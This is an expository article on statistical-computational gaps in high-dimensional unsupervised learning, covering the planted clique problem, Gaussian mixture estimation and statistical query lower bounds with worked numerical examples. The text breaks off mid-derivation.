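# Statistical-computational gaps in high-dimensional unsupervised learning

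## What a statistical-computational gap is

A statistical-computational gap is a range of conditions under which a data set holds enough information to solve an estimation problem, but no known algorithm solves it in a practical amount of time. Such gaps are common in high-dimensional statistics, where each data point consists of many numbers and the number of unknowns grows with the amount of data. The standard example is the search for a hidden group of mutually connected vertices in a random network. Others are fitting a mixture of several bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and estimating an average from partly corrupted data. In each case, an exhaustive search would find the answer from a modest amount of data but would take impractically long. Fast algorithms either need more data or a stronger pattern, or are not known at all. Wein (2025) points out in the survey *Computational Complexity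 of Statistics* that such gaps tend not to occur in classical statistics, where the number of unknowns stays fixed as the number of samples grows.

### Samples, tasks and running time

A sample is one independent draw from an unknown probability distribution. Two numbers describe a data set: n, the number of samples, and d, the dimension, which is how many coordinates each sample has. In unsupervised estimation the samples carry no labels, so an algorithm has to learn about the distribution from the bare points. (In supervised learning each example comes with a correct answer, and the aim is to predict the answers for new examples.)

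Three tasks come up repeatedly: detection, recovery, and density estimation. In detection, an algorithm decides whether data came from the null distribution, which is pure noise, or the planted distribution, which is noise with a hidden structure. Wein distinguishes strong detection, where the probabilities of both kinds of error shrink to zero as the problem grows, from weak detection, where the algorithm only has to beat random guessing by some fixed margin. In recovery, the algorithm must find the hidden structure itself. In density estimation, it must produce a description of the whole distribution that is close to the truth.

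"Close" usually refers to total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. It also has a direct meaning for detection. Suppose a fair coin decides whether P or Q generates the data. The best possible test picks whichever of the two gives the observed data the higher probability, and *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements* (2026) gives its chance of being right as ½ + TV/2. That settles the statistical side of a detection problem. It leaves the computational side open, because the planted probability is typically an average over every place where the structure could hide, and there may be astronomically many such places.

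An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input size. Theorists use this as a generous standard for "fast", which even a running time of d²⁰ meets. The sample complexity of a problem is the least number of samples with which some method succeeds, however slow. The computational sample complexity is the least number with which some polynomial-time method succeeds. A statistical-computational gap exists when the computational sample complexity exceeds the sample complexity. Researchers can rarely prove the value of the computational sample complexity, so they usually compare the sample complexity with the number of samples that the best known polynomial-time algorithm needs.

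### Two kinds of gap

Extra samples never make a problem harder, because an algorithm can ignore them, but they may or may not make it easier.

Extra samples sometimes make a faster algorithm possible. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) discusses estimating the covariance of a Gaussian (its spread in every direction) when a small fraction of the data is corrupted. For a fixed accuracy, a slow method can succeed with a number of samples proportional to the dimension d, while the polynomial-time methods the paper cites need about d². When d = 1,000, that is about a thousand samples compared with a million, ignoring constant factors.

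In other problems the obstacle is running time, and extra samples do not reduce it. For example, estimating the density of a mixture of k Gaussians in d dimensions to accuracy ε can be done with a number of samples polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. But the running time of the algorithms that Diakonikolas and colleagues survey grows like d raised to a power of at least k, which is not polynomial in the input size if k grows with d.

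A statistical-computational gap can be measured in the number of samples, the accuracy of the answer, or the strength of the hidden pattern. In the planted clique problem, the data consist of a single graph, and the clique's size takes the place of the sample size.

### The planted clique problem

A clique is a set of vertices in a graph with an edge between every two of them. In a graph drawn from the null distribution, each pair of the N vertices is joined independently with probability 1/2. A graph from the planted distribution is generated the same way, but then K vertices are chosen at random and every missing edge among them is added. (K is distinct from k, the number of mixture components.) Detection means determining which distribution a given graph came from, and recovery means identifying the K chosen vertices.

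The statistical threshold depends on how large a clique arises by chance. Merrill and Tsilivis give a short proof in *Planted Clique as a Case Study for Statistical-Computational Gaps*. The expected number of chance cliques on K vertices is the number of K-vertex sets times the probability that all their pairs are joined:

C(N, K) · 2^(−K(K−1)/2) ≤ 2^(−(K/2)(K − 1 − 2 log₂ N)).

At K = 2 log₂ N + 2, the right-hand side is 1/(2N). So in a large graph, a clique noticeably bigger than 2 log₂ N is almost certainly planted, and searching all sets of vertices will find it. For K below (2 − δ) log₂ N, where δ is any positive constant, no test of any kind achieves strong detection. Wein expects recovery to be impossible there too, but knows of no proof.

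For N = 10,000, the threshold 2 log₂ N is about 27, but this large-N formula overshoots somewhat at that size. The exact formula for the expected number of chance cliques gives about 12 on 21 vertices and about 0.0025 on 22.

Fast algorithms need far larger cliques, and the crudest of them, counting edges, shows where the scale √N comes from. A random graph on 10,000 vertices has about 25 million edges, with a standard deviation of about 3,500. Planting a clique of size K adds about K²/4 edges. For K = 27 that is fewer than 200, too few to distinguish from random variation. For K = 100 it is about 2,500, most of one standard deviation, and for K = 300 it is more than 22,000, or more than six standard deviations. In general, the standard deviation is proportional to N, so K²/4 becomes comparable to it when K is of order √N, which is 100 for N = 10,000.

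Recovery takes a little more work. Kunisky and Mao (2026) list the known methods in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (their n is N here). Kučera observed in 1995 that when K exceeds a constant times √(N log N), the clique vertices are the K vertices with the most neighbours. In 1998 Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov removed the logarithm with an algorithm that works for K ≥ 10√N. It finds the clique from the second eigenvector of the adjacency matrix, the table of zeros and ones that records which pairs of vertices are joined.

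They also showed how to find smaller cliques by using more time. The algorithm guesses a few vertices that might belong to the clique and keeps only their common neighbours. Each correct guess roughly halves the rest of the graph but leaves the clique nearly whole, so the clique becomes larger relative to the graph that remains. If the clique size is any fixed fraction of √N, the number of guesses needed does not depend on N. The total time therefore stays polynomial, though its exponent grows as the fraction shrinks. This is why the polynomial-time threshold is given as "of order √N", and the figure of 100 is only its approximate scale.

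Between the two thresholds an algorithm does exist, but a slow one. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, describe it in three steps:

1. List all sets of 2 log₂ N vertices.
2. For each set that forms a clique, collect the vertices adjacent to all of its members.
3. One of the resulting collections is the planted clique.

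The search takes N^O(log N) steps. Theorists call this running time quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than every fixed power of N but far slower than an exponential. For N = 10,000, there are nearly 10⁸⁰ sets of 27 vertices to check. No faster method is known when K is below √N by a factor of some fixed power of N. Wein still counts planted clique among the easiest of the hard problems, because for many others the evidence suggests nearly exponential running times inside the gap.

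Feldman and colleagues give a version of the problem with samples, in which random strings of N bits replace the graph. Most strings are pure coin tosses, but with probability K/N a string has ones in the same K hidden positions. Each string lists the neighbours of one new vertex, so N strings make up a bipartite random graph with a planted bipartite clique. The number of strings can vary, and a larger but still polynomial number turns an apparently intractable problem into an easy one.

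### What changed in September 2026

Kunisky and Mao's result concerns the constant in front of √N. Before it, the best algorithm running in roughly N² steps, about the time it takes to read the graph, was a message-passing algorithm by Deshpande and Montanari that recovers cliques of size K ≥ √(N/e) ≈ 0.61√N. Kunisky and Mao recover cliques larger than 0.332√N in about N^ω steps, where N^ω is roughly the number of steps needed to multiply two N × N matrices. The best earlier method for cliques of that size took about N³ steps.

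The algorithm computes signed counts of small patterns. It marks each pair of vertices +1 if an edge joins them and −1 if not. It then takes a small pattern, such as a tree on a handful of vertices, places it on the graph in every possible way, multiplies the marks under its edges each time, and adds up the products. In a purely random graph the products cancel on average. Wherever the pattern falls wholly inside a planted clique, the product is +1, which raises the sum. Counting larger families of patterns reveals smaller cliques but takes longer. Counting only trees gives the old constant 0.61. Using slightly more complex patterns, graphs of treewidth at most 2, lowers it to 0.332, and fast matrix multiplication makes counting them practical. A second method combines tree counts with the guessing trick of Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov, and does better still for most smaller cliques.

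| Clique size divided by √N | Earlier exponent of N | Exponent in Kunisky and Mao |
|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.429 | 2.50 | 2.04 |
| 0.332 | 3.00 | 2.37 |
| 0.303 | 3.00 | 2.37 |
| 0.215 | 3.50 | 2.79 |
| 0.107 | 4.50 | 3.72 |

These exponents are for algorithms that may use randomness, and they assume ω ≈ 2.371, the value current in September. OpenAI has since proved ω ≤ 9/4, which lowers the entries of 2.37 to 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an elementary proof that constructs the algorithms explicitly. The order √N is unchanged, and none of these algorithms works in polynomial time once K becomes a vanishing fraction of √N.

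### Why NP-hardness does not settle the matter

Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP). But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that planted clique is hard. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the largest clique in every graph, but an algorithm for planted clique only has to succeed on most graphs from one particular random procedure. Polynomial-time algorithms that do this exist for K well above √N.

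Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, faced the same difficulty in another setting. Their test requires computing the largest variance of the data along any direction with few non-zero coordinates. Approximating this quantity even very roughly is NP-hard for an arbitrary matrix. But their matrix comes from random data, and they need the value only up to a constant factor and only for most draws. They cite graph bisection (splitting a network into equal halves while cutting few links) as a problem that can be hard in the worst case but easy on average.

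An unconditional proof that planted clique is hard is also out of reach for now, because it would imply P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find the largest clique in any graph, planted or not. Even assuming P ≠ NP, nobody knows how to derive hardness for random inputs of this sort.

Researchers therefore work from separate conjectures about random inputs. The planted clique conjecture holds that for every fixed δ > 0 no polynomial-time algorithm achieves strong detection when K ≤ N^(1/2−δ). Decades of attempts have not refuted it. In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) build an encryption scheme partly on a stronger form of the conjecture, and they know of no polynomial-time algorithm that works when K is below order √N. They also cite a proof by Hirahara and Shimizu that the conjecture is true for finding the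 clique if and only if it is true for detecting it. A conjecture that has survived for decades can still be false. In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a worst-case assumption from 1999 on which hundreds of published lower bounds depend, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recount in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*.

### A short history

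Jerrum (1992) and Kučera (1995) introduced planted clique as a possibly easier variant of an older question of Karp's about large cliques in random graphs. Separately, learning theorists asked whether extra data could reduce computing time. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*, trace that question to Decatur and colleagues (1998) and Servedio (2000), who used cryptographic functions to build artificial classification problems that were intractable with a few examples and easy with more. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs via Convex Relaxation* (2012) formalized the trade-off for estimation problems. It showed that known running times fall as data sets grow, but did not prove that small data sets require long running times. In 2013, Berthet and Rigollet proved a lower bound for a natural unsupervised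 problem, sparse principal component analysis, assuming that planted clique is hard. The same year, Daniely and colleagues proved a conditional lower bound for a natural supervised problem. Feldman and colleagues had meanwhile extended the statistical query (SQ) model, in which an algorithm receives approximate averages instead of samples, from supervised learning to any problem about an unknown distribution. They proved that SQ algorithms need N^Ω(log N) queries to detect the two-sided planted clique below √N. In 2017, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart extended SQ lower bounds to Gaussian mixtures and to estimation from corrupted data.

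### How to judge a claimed gap

The theory has no single test for a gap. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several frameworks that fail in different cases, so it makes sense to apply more than one and to choose their order carefully.

1. Fix the problem exactly: the distribution of the data, the task and the permitted error. The task matters because thresholds can differ. If the hidden part of a graph is merely denser than the rest and not a full clique, counting edges sometimes detects it in a regime where no fast method is known to locate it.
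2. Measure both sides. Show how many samples some method needs, however slow, and show that fewer will not do. Then find the best polynomial-time algorithm. A weak algorithm on the fast side produces a gap that is only a lack of effort.
3. Prove a lower bound against a broad class of algorithms. SQ algorithms are the usual choice for unsupervised problems, and the proof needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only that class.
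4. Check the prediction by other methods. SQ bounds can be too pessimistic: in one problem about a four-dimensional array of noisy numbers, Maleki and colleagues report that SQ algorithms need at least about d³ samples where an efficient eigenvector-type method succeeds with d².
5. Look for algorithms outside the class. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way to solve linear equations, is the best-known method that approximate averages cannot imitate, and a problem with hidden algebraic structure may yield to it or to something similar.
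6. Try to derive the hardness from a problem that many people have already tried and failed to solve. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then break the older one as well.

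## Measuring both sides of the gap: the example of Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture model describes data that come from several groups. To draw a point, roll a k-sided die that shows face i with probability wᵢ, then draw from the i-th Gaussian, which has its own mean μᵢ and covariance matrix Σᵢ. The density is

p = w₁ N(μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_k N(μ_k, Σ_k).

An algorithm receives the points but not which Gaussian each one came from. The model is a good example because theorists know its sample complexity almost exactly, and fairly small changes in the assumptions turn the learning problem from apparently intractable to easy.

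### Counting samples with a list and a tournament

The method that establishes the sample complexity can be extremely slow. One simple method lists candidate mixtures, at least one of them close to the true mixture, and uses the data only to choose among them.

Take d = 100, k = 5 and a target accuracy of ε = 0.1 in total variation distance. Each component has 100 parameters in its mean and 5,050 in its symmetric covariance matrix, so five components have 25,750, ignoring the four free weights, which are negligible here. Suppose known bounds confine every parameter to an interval, and allow 10,000 evenly spaced values for each. The list then has 10,000^25,750 = 10^103,000 candidates.

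A tournament picks the winner:

1. For each pair of candidates f and g, find the region of space where f has the higher density. The probability that f assigns to this region exceeds the probability that g assigns to it by exactly TV(f, g), so no other region separates the two better.
2. Count the fraction of the samples that fall in the region, and record how far each candidate's prediction misses it.
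3. Score each candidate by its worst miss over all its matches. The lowest score wins.

If the best candidate is within α of the truth and every observed fraction is within t of the true probability, then the winner is within 3α + 2t of the truth. The best candidate's worst miss is at most α + t, and the winner's is no larger. In the match between these two, both predictions are therefore within α + t of the same observed fraction, so the two candidates are at most 2(α + t) apart. Adding the best candidate's distance from the truth, at most α, gives the bound.

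It remains to ask how many samples make all the observed fractions accurate at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray, a single fraction misses by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). A list of M candidates has fewer than M²/2 pairs, so the chance that any of them misses is below δ once

n ≥ log(M²/δ) / (2t²).

*Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussian Mixtures* (Ashtiani, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) uses the same bound with a slightly different constant inside the logarithm. The bound depends on the size of the list only through its logarithm, which is about 237,000 in the example. With t = 0.1, the formula gives about 24 million samples, and the final error is a little above 0.2. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes t ≈ 0.04 and about 150 million samples. A data set of that size is large but obtainable, whereas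 the tournament has about 10^206,000 matches.

### Building the list from the data

A fixed grid works only with known bounds on the parameters. Without them it can fail badly, because two covariance matrices can agree closely in every entry and still describe Gaussians at total variation distance 1, the maximum, as Ashtiani and colleagues show. This happens when the data have almost no spread in some direction. The remedy is to generate the candidates from a first batch of samples.

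Ashtiani and Mehrabian (2018), in *Some techniques in density estimation*, explain the idea by giving each point the colour of the component that produced it. If the colours were visible, it would be easy to compute the mean and covariance of the points of each colour and use each colour's share of the points as its weight. A single Gaussian takes about d²/ε² points to learn this way. Because the colours are hidden, the algorithm tries every colouring and turns each into a candidate mixture. One colouring is correct, so one candidate is close to the true mixture, and the algorithm runs the tournament on fresh samples to choose among the candidates.

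The running example has about kd²/ε² = 5 million points and 5^5,000,000 colourings, or roughly 10^3,500,000 candidates. The tournament needs kd²/ε⁴ samples, up to logarithmic factors, which is hundreds of millions here. One factor of 1/ε² comes from the logarithm of the number of candidates, and the tournament adds the other.

Ashtiani and colleagues removed the extra 1/ε² by observing that a colouring contains far more information than is needed to specify a candidate. About d log d points from a Gaussian are enough to roughly outline the ellipsoid around which the rest gather. Another d² or so bits, up to logarithmic factors, specify how to combine those points into the ellipsoid's centre and axes. Listing all such combinations of points and bits, instead of all colourings, gives a much shorter list and a sample complexity of kd²/ε².

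They also proved that no method can succeed with fewer samples, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof constructs a family of 2^Ω(d²) covariance matrices whose Gaussians are clearly different in total variation, yet so similar that each sample provides very little information about which Gaussian produced it. Placing k such Gaussians far apart multiplies the number of samples needed by k, since each sample then provides information about only one component. Their algorithm runs in time 2^(kd²), again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

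The precision needed on this side depends on the gap being measured. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) use a cruder version of the colouring argument that needs about d²k³/ε⁵ samples. This bound is precise enough to compare with running times like d^k, but too loose to support a claim that fast algorithms need the square of the optimal number of samples.

The slow search is also avoidable in one dimension, because a few polynomial pieces approximate each Gaussian well and fitting piecewise polynomials is fast. *Density estimation for Hellinger via minimum-distance estimators* (2026) reduces the running time of this approach to about n log⁵ n. Ashtiani and Mehrabian note that in high dimensions, the number of pieces or their degree would have to grow exponentially with d.

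### A statistical cost that looks like a gap

The goal of parameter estimation is to recover the weights, means and covariances themselves, which can require many samples even with unlimited computing power. Two one-dimensional mixtures show why. All their components have variance 1, and a small number γ sets the distance between the components' centres.

- Mixture A has weight 3/4 at −γ and weight 1/4 at 3γ.
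- Mixture B has weight 1/4 at −3γ and weight 3/4 at γ.

In both mixtures the centres have mean 0 and second moment 3γ². They first differ in the third moment, which is 6γ³ for A and −6γ³ for B. With noise added to the centres, telling A from B takes on the order of 1/γ⁶ samples, with tens of thousands needed at γ = 0.1 and tens of billions at γ = 0.01. A similar pair of mixtures with k components agrees in the first 2k − 2 moments, and the number of samples needed rises to about 1/γ^(4k−2). For k = 5 and γ = 0.1 that is 10¹⁸ samples, ignoring constants.

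Diakonikolas and colleagues cite Moitra and Valiant (2010) and Hardt and Price (2015) for the general lower bound of (1/γ)^Ω(k) samples, which holds even in one dimension. This exponential growth is not a statistical-computational gap, because an algorithm with unlimited computing power would still need that many samples. Anyone who looked only at the running times of parameter-learning algorithms could easily mistake it for one. The lower bound does not apply to density estimation, because A and B have almost the same density and either is an acceptable answer.

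A claim of a gap for parameter estimation therefore needs hard instances whose components barely overlap. For such instances, a good density estimate also determines the parameters. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if two mixtures each have nearly disjoint components, and the distance between the mixtures is polynomially small in k, then their components can be matched one to one. The proof has to rule out mismatches that could arise because a very wide Gaussian can overlap two narrow ones that are far apart.

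Their own hard mixtures pass this check. Each consists of k thin, parallel, almost disjoint slabs, nicknamed "parallel pancakes". About k log d samples suffice to learn a mixture from this family, but any SQ algorithm needs d^Ω(k) time.

### Distances, eigenvectors and moments

On the computational side, the three main techniques are easiest to compare on spherical mixtures, where every component has identity covariance and only the centres differ.

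Clustering by distance groups points that lie close together. The squared distance between two points from the same component averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). If the points come from components whose centres are Δ apart, the average is 2d + Δ². At d = 100, the same-component average is 200 and the standard deviation is 28, so a separation of Δ = 3 adds only 9, about a third of a standard deviation. Yet someone who knew the centres of two equally common components at that separation could label 93% of the points correctly. According to Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures*, Δ² has to exceed √(d log n) by a large constant factor for distances to show which pairs, among all of them, share a component.

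Spectral methods first discard directions that contain only noise. The k centres span at most k dimensions. The second-moment matrix of the data (the average of x xᵀ) equals the identity plus the sum of wᵢ μᵢ μᵢᵀ, so with enough samples its top k eigenvectors recover that span. Projecting the data onto the span reduces the noise in squared distances from scale √d to √k, and clustering then works once Δ² is above roughly √k. This helps only when k is smaller than d. Carpentier and Verzelen describe 2d centres, two on each coordinate axis at equal distances from the origin, for which the second-moment matrix is a multiple of the identity and its eigenvectors carry no information. Spectral methods also fail on parallel pancakes, which have far fewer components, because their overall variance is the same in every direction.

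The method of moments goes back to Karl Pearson, who introduced it in 1894 for mixtures on the line. It computes averages of powers of the data and solves for the parameters that would produce them. In d dimensions the moment of order m is a tensor, an array with d^m entries. For spherical mixtures, suitable polynomials cancel the noise: on the line, for instance, x³ − 3x averages exactly to the third moment of the centres. The corresponding third-order tensor in d dimensions is

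T = w₁ μ₁⊗μ₁⊗μ₁ + … + w_k μ_k⊗μ_k⊗μ_k.

If the centres are linearly independent, ordinary linear algebra can decompose T. Multiplying T along one mode by a random vector a gives a matrix M_a, and a second random vector b gives M_b. Within the span of the centres, the eigenvectors of M_a M_b⁻¹ point along the centres.

For general mixtures, with unknown and different covariances, no fixed order of moments is enough. *Computational Lower Bounds for Statistical Estimation Problems* (Diakonikolas, 2018) notes that parallel pancakes can match pure Gaussian noise in their first 2k − 1 moments. At d = 100 and k = 5, the first informative tensor then has order ten and 10²⁰ entries. *Dimension Reduction via Sum-of-Squares and Improved Clustering Algorithms for Non-Spherical Mixtures* (2024) recounts that the first algorithms for arbitrary mixtures, from 2010, needed time and samples of order (d/w_min)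 raised to the power k^poly(k), where w_min is the smallest weight. The best algorithms now take d^O(k) time, according to *On Learning Parallel Pancakes with Mostly Uniform Weights* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025). The sample complexity, by contrast, is kd²/ε².

### Assumptions that lower the exponent

Some added assumptions make the running time collapse, and they show where the difficulty sits.

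One assumption, called the smoothed setting, is that an adversary chooses the centres and each then receives a small random perturbation. Third-order tensors suffice when the centres are linearly independent, but if the centres are almost dependent, the decomposition greatly magnifies sampling errors. *Undercomplete Decomposition of Symmetric Tensors in Linear Time* (2024) proves that, for tensors with no more terms than dimensions, the factor by which errors grow after a Gaussian perturbation is, with high probability, at most polynomial in the dimension and in the inverse size of the perturbation. Smoothing also reduces the number of samples needed. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe it as a way to avoid the (1/γ)^Ω(k) samples that overlapping components can require. An algorithm for smoothed mixtures therefore does not contradict a lower bound for worst-case mixtures, whose centres may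 all lie on a line.

Another assumption concerns the weights, some of which are as small as 2^(−k) in the original parallel pancakes. *Beyond Parallel Pancakes* (2021) gave an algorithm for well-separated components with collinear centres and a common covariance. The exponent of d in its sample size is of order log(1/w_min). Later work, which Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues review, drops the collinearity assumption and clusters 99% of the points in time d^O(log 1/w_min). So with equal weights, the exponent is of order log k instead of k.

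A short argument in the 2025 paper explains the improvement. For any non-negative function f, the average of f² over k equally weighted points is at most k times the square of the average of f. Suppose the points matched the standard Gaussian in their first 16 moments, and take f = x⁸. For the Gaussian, the average of x¹⁶ is 2,027,025 and the average of x⁸ is 105, so k must be at least 2,027,025/105² ≈ 184. A hundred equally weighted points must therefore differ from the Gaussian in at least one of the first 16 moments, and this low-order difference reveals the mixture. With freely chosen weights, a hundred points can match the first 199 moments.

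The same paper proves that d^Ω(log k) is unavoidable for SQ algorithms even with equal weights. It also finds that a few arbitrary weights make detection only somewhat harder. If k′ of the weights are arbitrary, the rest are equal, and the pancakes' thickness is fixed, detecting them takes (kd)^O(k′ + log k) plus about (log k)/w_min samples.

The third assumption is sphericity, and it helps the most. The obstacle used to be that separating close centres requires moments of an order that grows with k, and tensors of that order are too large even to write down in polynomial time. Diakonikolas and Kane (2024), in *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models*, avoid writing them down. Building on work by Liu and Li (2022), their algorithm computes a compact description of the tensor, from which it can approximate the tensor's inner products with other compactly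 described tensors. This gives two polynomial-time results:

- For density estimation, no separation is needed if all the centres lie in a ball of radius O(√log k).
- For parameter estimation with equal weights, a separation of order √log(k/ε) is enough if the largest distance between centres is comparable to the smallest.

The order √log k is also the statistical limit, below which no method can learn the centres from polynomially many samples. Liu and Li's earlier algorithm needs slightly more separation, (log k)^(1/2+c) for some constant c > 0, but requires no assumption about the largest distance. For density estimation with centres anywhere in space, the fastest known method, according to the 2024 paper, takes quasi-polynomial time, poly(d)·(k/ε)^O(log² k). *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (2025) reaches a similar bound by score matching, the training method behind diffusion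 models.

### What remains for spherical mixtures

A super-polynomial gap seems unlikely for well-separated spherical mixtures, but there can still be a gap in the number of samples. Estimates of its size are still changing from month to month.

One apparent gap, for mixtures with a fixed number k of components and bounded centres that may overlap, closed in August 2026. The optimal error is of order √(d/n) in Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two densities. For three or more components, the best polynomial-time guarantee had been (d/n)^(1/4). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 at d = 100 takes a million samples at that rate and ten thousand at the optimal rate. *Sharp proper estimation of fixed-component Gaussian location mixtures in polynomial time* (He and Cheng, 2026) achieves the optimal rate for every fixed k. The algorithm uses moments to find a subspace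 that captures the centres well enough and whose dimension depends only on k, then tries every candidate on a grid inside it.

The method can therefore search a list of candidates again, now in a space small enough for the search to count as polynomial. The search is still prohibitively long. For k = 3, the subspace can have 38 dimensions, so three centres and two free weights make 116 parameters. With a grid spacing of about 1/√n in each parameter, the list can reach order n⁵⁸ candidates. He and Cheng present the method as a result in complexity theory and do not claim that it is practical.

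When k grows, the evidence for a gap comes from low-degree polynomials, a class of estimators that often performs as well as the best known fast algorithms. *Computational lower bounds in latent models* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025) compares the separation that clustering needs with and without limits on computing. With unlimited computing, Δ² must be of order log k + √(dk log k / n). Low-degree polynomials can fail when Δ² is below the smaller of √d and √(dk²/n), up to logarithmic factors. Where the terms with n dominate, the two requirements differ by a factor of about √k. With a large enough polynomial number of samples, the difference nearly disappears, because Liu and Li's algorithm then works.

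It was unclear how many samples were needed when k is greater than d. *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (2026) used centres taken from an error-correcting code to give the first lower bound polynomially above dk² for clustering at small separations, namely k²d^(3/2). In November, Carpentier and Verzelen settled most of the question for randomly placed centres. They write k = d^(p/2) and round p up to the next whole number q. If the separation grows more slowly than every power of k, low-degree polynomials need about k²d^(q/2) samples, and this number suffices when p is not a whole number.

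The number q is the lowest order at which the moment tensor contains useful information about the groups. At lower orders, the random positions of the centres cause fluctuations that are larger than the signal and do not shrink with more samples.

For d = 10,000 and k = 100,000, p is 2.5 and q is 3. Ignoring logarithmic and other slowly growing factors, an algorithm with unlimited computing power needs on the order of dk = 10⁹ samples, while low-degree polynomials need about 10¹⁶. The second figure is evidence of what fast algorithms need, but not proof, especially since the standard conjecture linking low-degree polynomials to all polynomial-time algorithms has recently turned out to be false. Carpentier and Verzelen find that making the random centres symmetric about the origin raises the requirement further, so random centres are not the hardest case. They conjecture that k³d samples,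 or 10¹⁹ in this example, are enough for every arrangement of centres.

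## The statistical query model and what its lower bounds say

The best known algorithms for general Gaussian mixtures run in time d^O(k), but a faster one could still be found. A proof that every algorithm in some large class is slow gives stronger evidence of a gap. For unsupervised problems, that class is usually the statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which work from approximate averages instead of samples.

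Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model in the 1990s to design learning algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) explains that this works because randomly flipped labels change each average in a predictable way, so an algorithm that needs only averages can correct for the change. Feldman and colleagues extended the model to problems without labels.

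### Two oracles

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers one kind of question. The basic SQ oracle, STAT(τ), takes a function h that assigns every possible data point x a number between −1 and 1. If the data come from a distribution D, it returns some value v with

|v − E_{x∼D}[h(x)]| ≤ τ.

Any value in this range is a legal answer. The number τ is the tolerance.

A fixed tolerance undervalues real data when the query concerns a rare event. Feldman and colleagues therefore defined a second oracle, VSTAT(t), whose tolerance depends on the query. It takes a function h with values between 0 and 1, and if p is the true average of h, it returns some v with

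|v − p| ≤ max{1/t, √(p(1 − p)/t)}.

The square root is the standard deviation of a frequency estimated from t samples, so VSTAT(t) is about as accurate as an estimate from t samples. With t = 10,000, the tolerance is 0.005 for an event of probability 1/2 and about 0.0003 for an event of probability 0.001. STAT would need the equivalent of ten million samples to guarantee a tolerance of 0.0003 for every query.

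Both oracles are still in use, for instance in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026). The choice between them matters when a bound has to distinguish d samples from d². It matters less for super-polynomial bounds because the two oracles are quadratically related, as *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) notes.

### Samples can replace the oracle, but not the reverse

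Anyone with samples can play the part of STAT by averaging h over the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, one data set answers q queries to within τ, except with probability δ, once

n ≥ 2 log(2q/δ)/τ².

Answering a million queries with tolerance 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure takes about 380,000 samples, assuming the algorithm fixes its queries in advance. If later queries depend on earlier answers, the answers can be misleading, and the simplest remedy is to draw fresh samples for each query. Reyzin also describes a method from privacy research that needs fewer samples. It adds a little noise to each answer so that one data set can be used for many adaptive queries.

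The oracle cannot replace the samples in the same way. A query function takes one point at a time, and the oracle returns only its average. An algorithm that holds the data can compare two points, combine many in a single calculation, or reuse the same point. The one-bit oracle that Feldman and colleagues study, 1-STAT, draws a new sample for every question. If it instead answered every question about the same random 50-bit string, fifty yes-or-no questions would reveal the string and the restriction would disappear.

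### What the model covers

Most standard methods need only averages:

- **Moments.** Every entry of a moment tensor is an average. To fit the definition, the algorithm cuts off rare large values and rescales the rest.
- **Spectral methods.** In 100 dimensions, 5,050 queries give an approximate second-moment matrix, and computing its eigenvectors requires no more data.
- **Expectation maximisation.** This method alternates between guessing which component produced each point and re-estimating the components. Let rᵢ(x) be the probability, under the current estimates, that component i produced x. The new centre is E[rᵢ(x)x]/E[rᵢ(x)], a ratio of averages. For five components in 100 dimensions, one round of updating the centres takes 505 queries.
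- **Convex optimisation.** Its gradients are averages over the data.

Feldman and colleagues add k-means clustering, simulated annealing and several other methods to the list of algorithms that fit the statistical query (SQ) model. Some algorithms needed adapting. The perceptron, an early rule for learning a linear classifier one example at a time, did not seem to fit the model until researchers found an SQ counterpart.

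The best-known exception is Gaussian elimination. Reyzin also lists hashing and bucketing, which sort data points into bins. Lattice reduction, a method for finding short combinations of integer vectors, is another algebraic technique outside the usual classes of algorithms. According to Wein, it has broken several suspected computational barriers, all in problems with almost no noise.

### Why many unrelated alternatives are hard to tell from noise

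SQ lower bounds rest on a counting argument. Let D₀ be the null distribution and let D₁, …, D_m be the planted distributions, one for each place where the structure could hide. The function

gᵢ(x) = Dᵢ(x)/D₀(x) − 1

records how much more or less likely each point is under Dᵢ than under D₀. It also determines what any query can detect, since

E_{Dᵢ}[h] − E_{D₀}[h] = E_{D₀}[h(x) gᵢ(x)].

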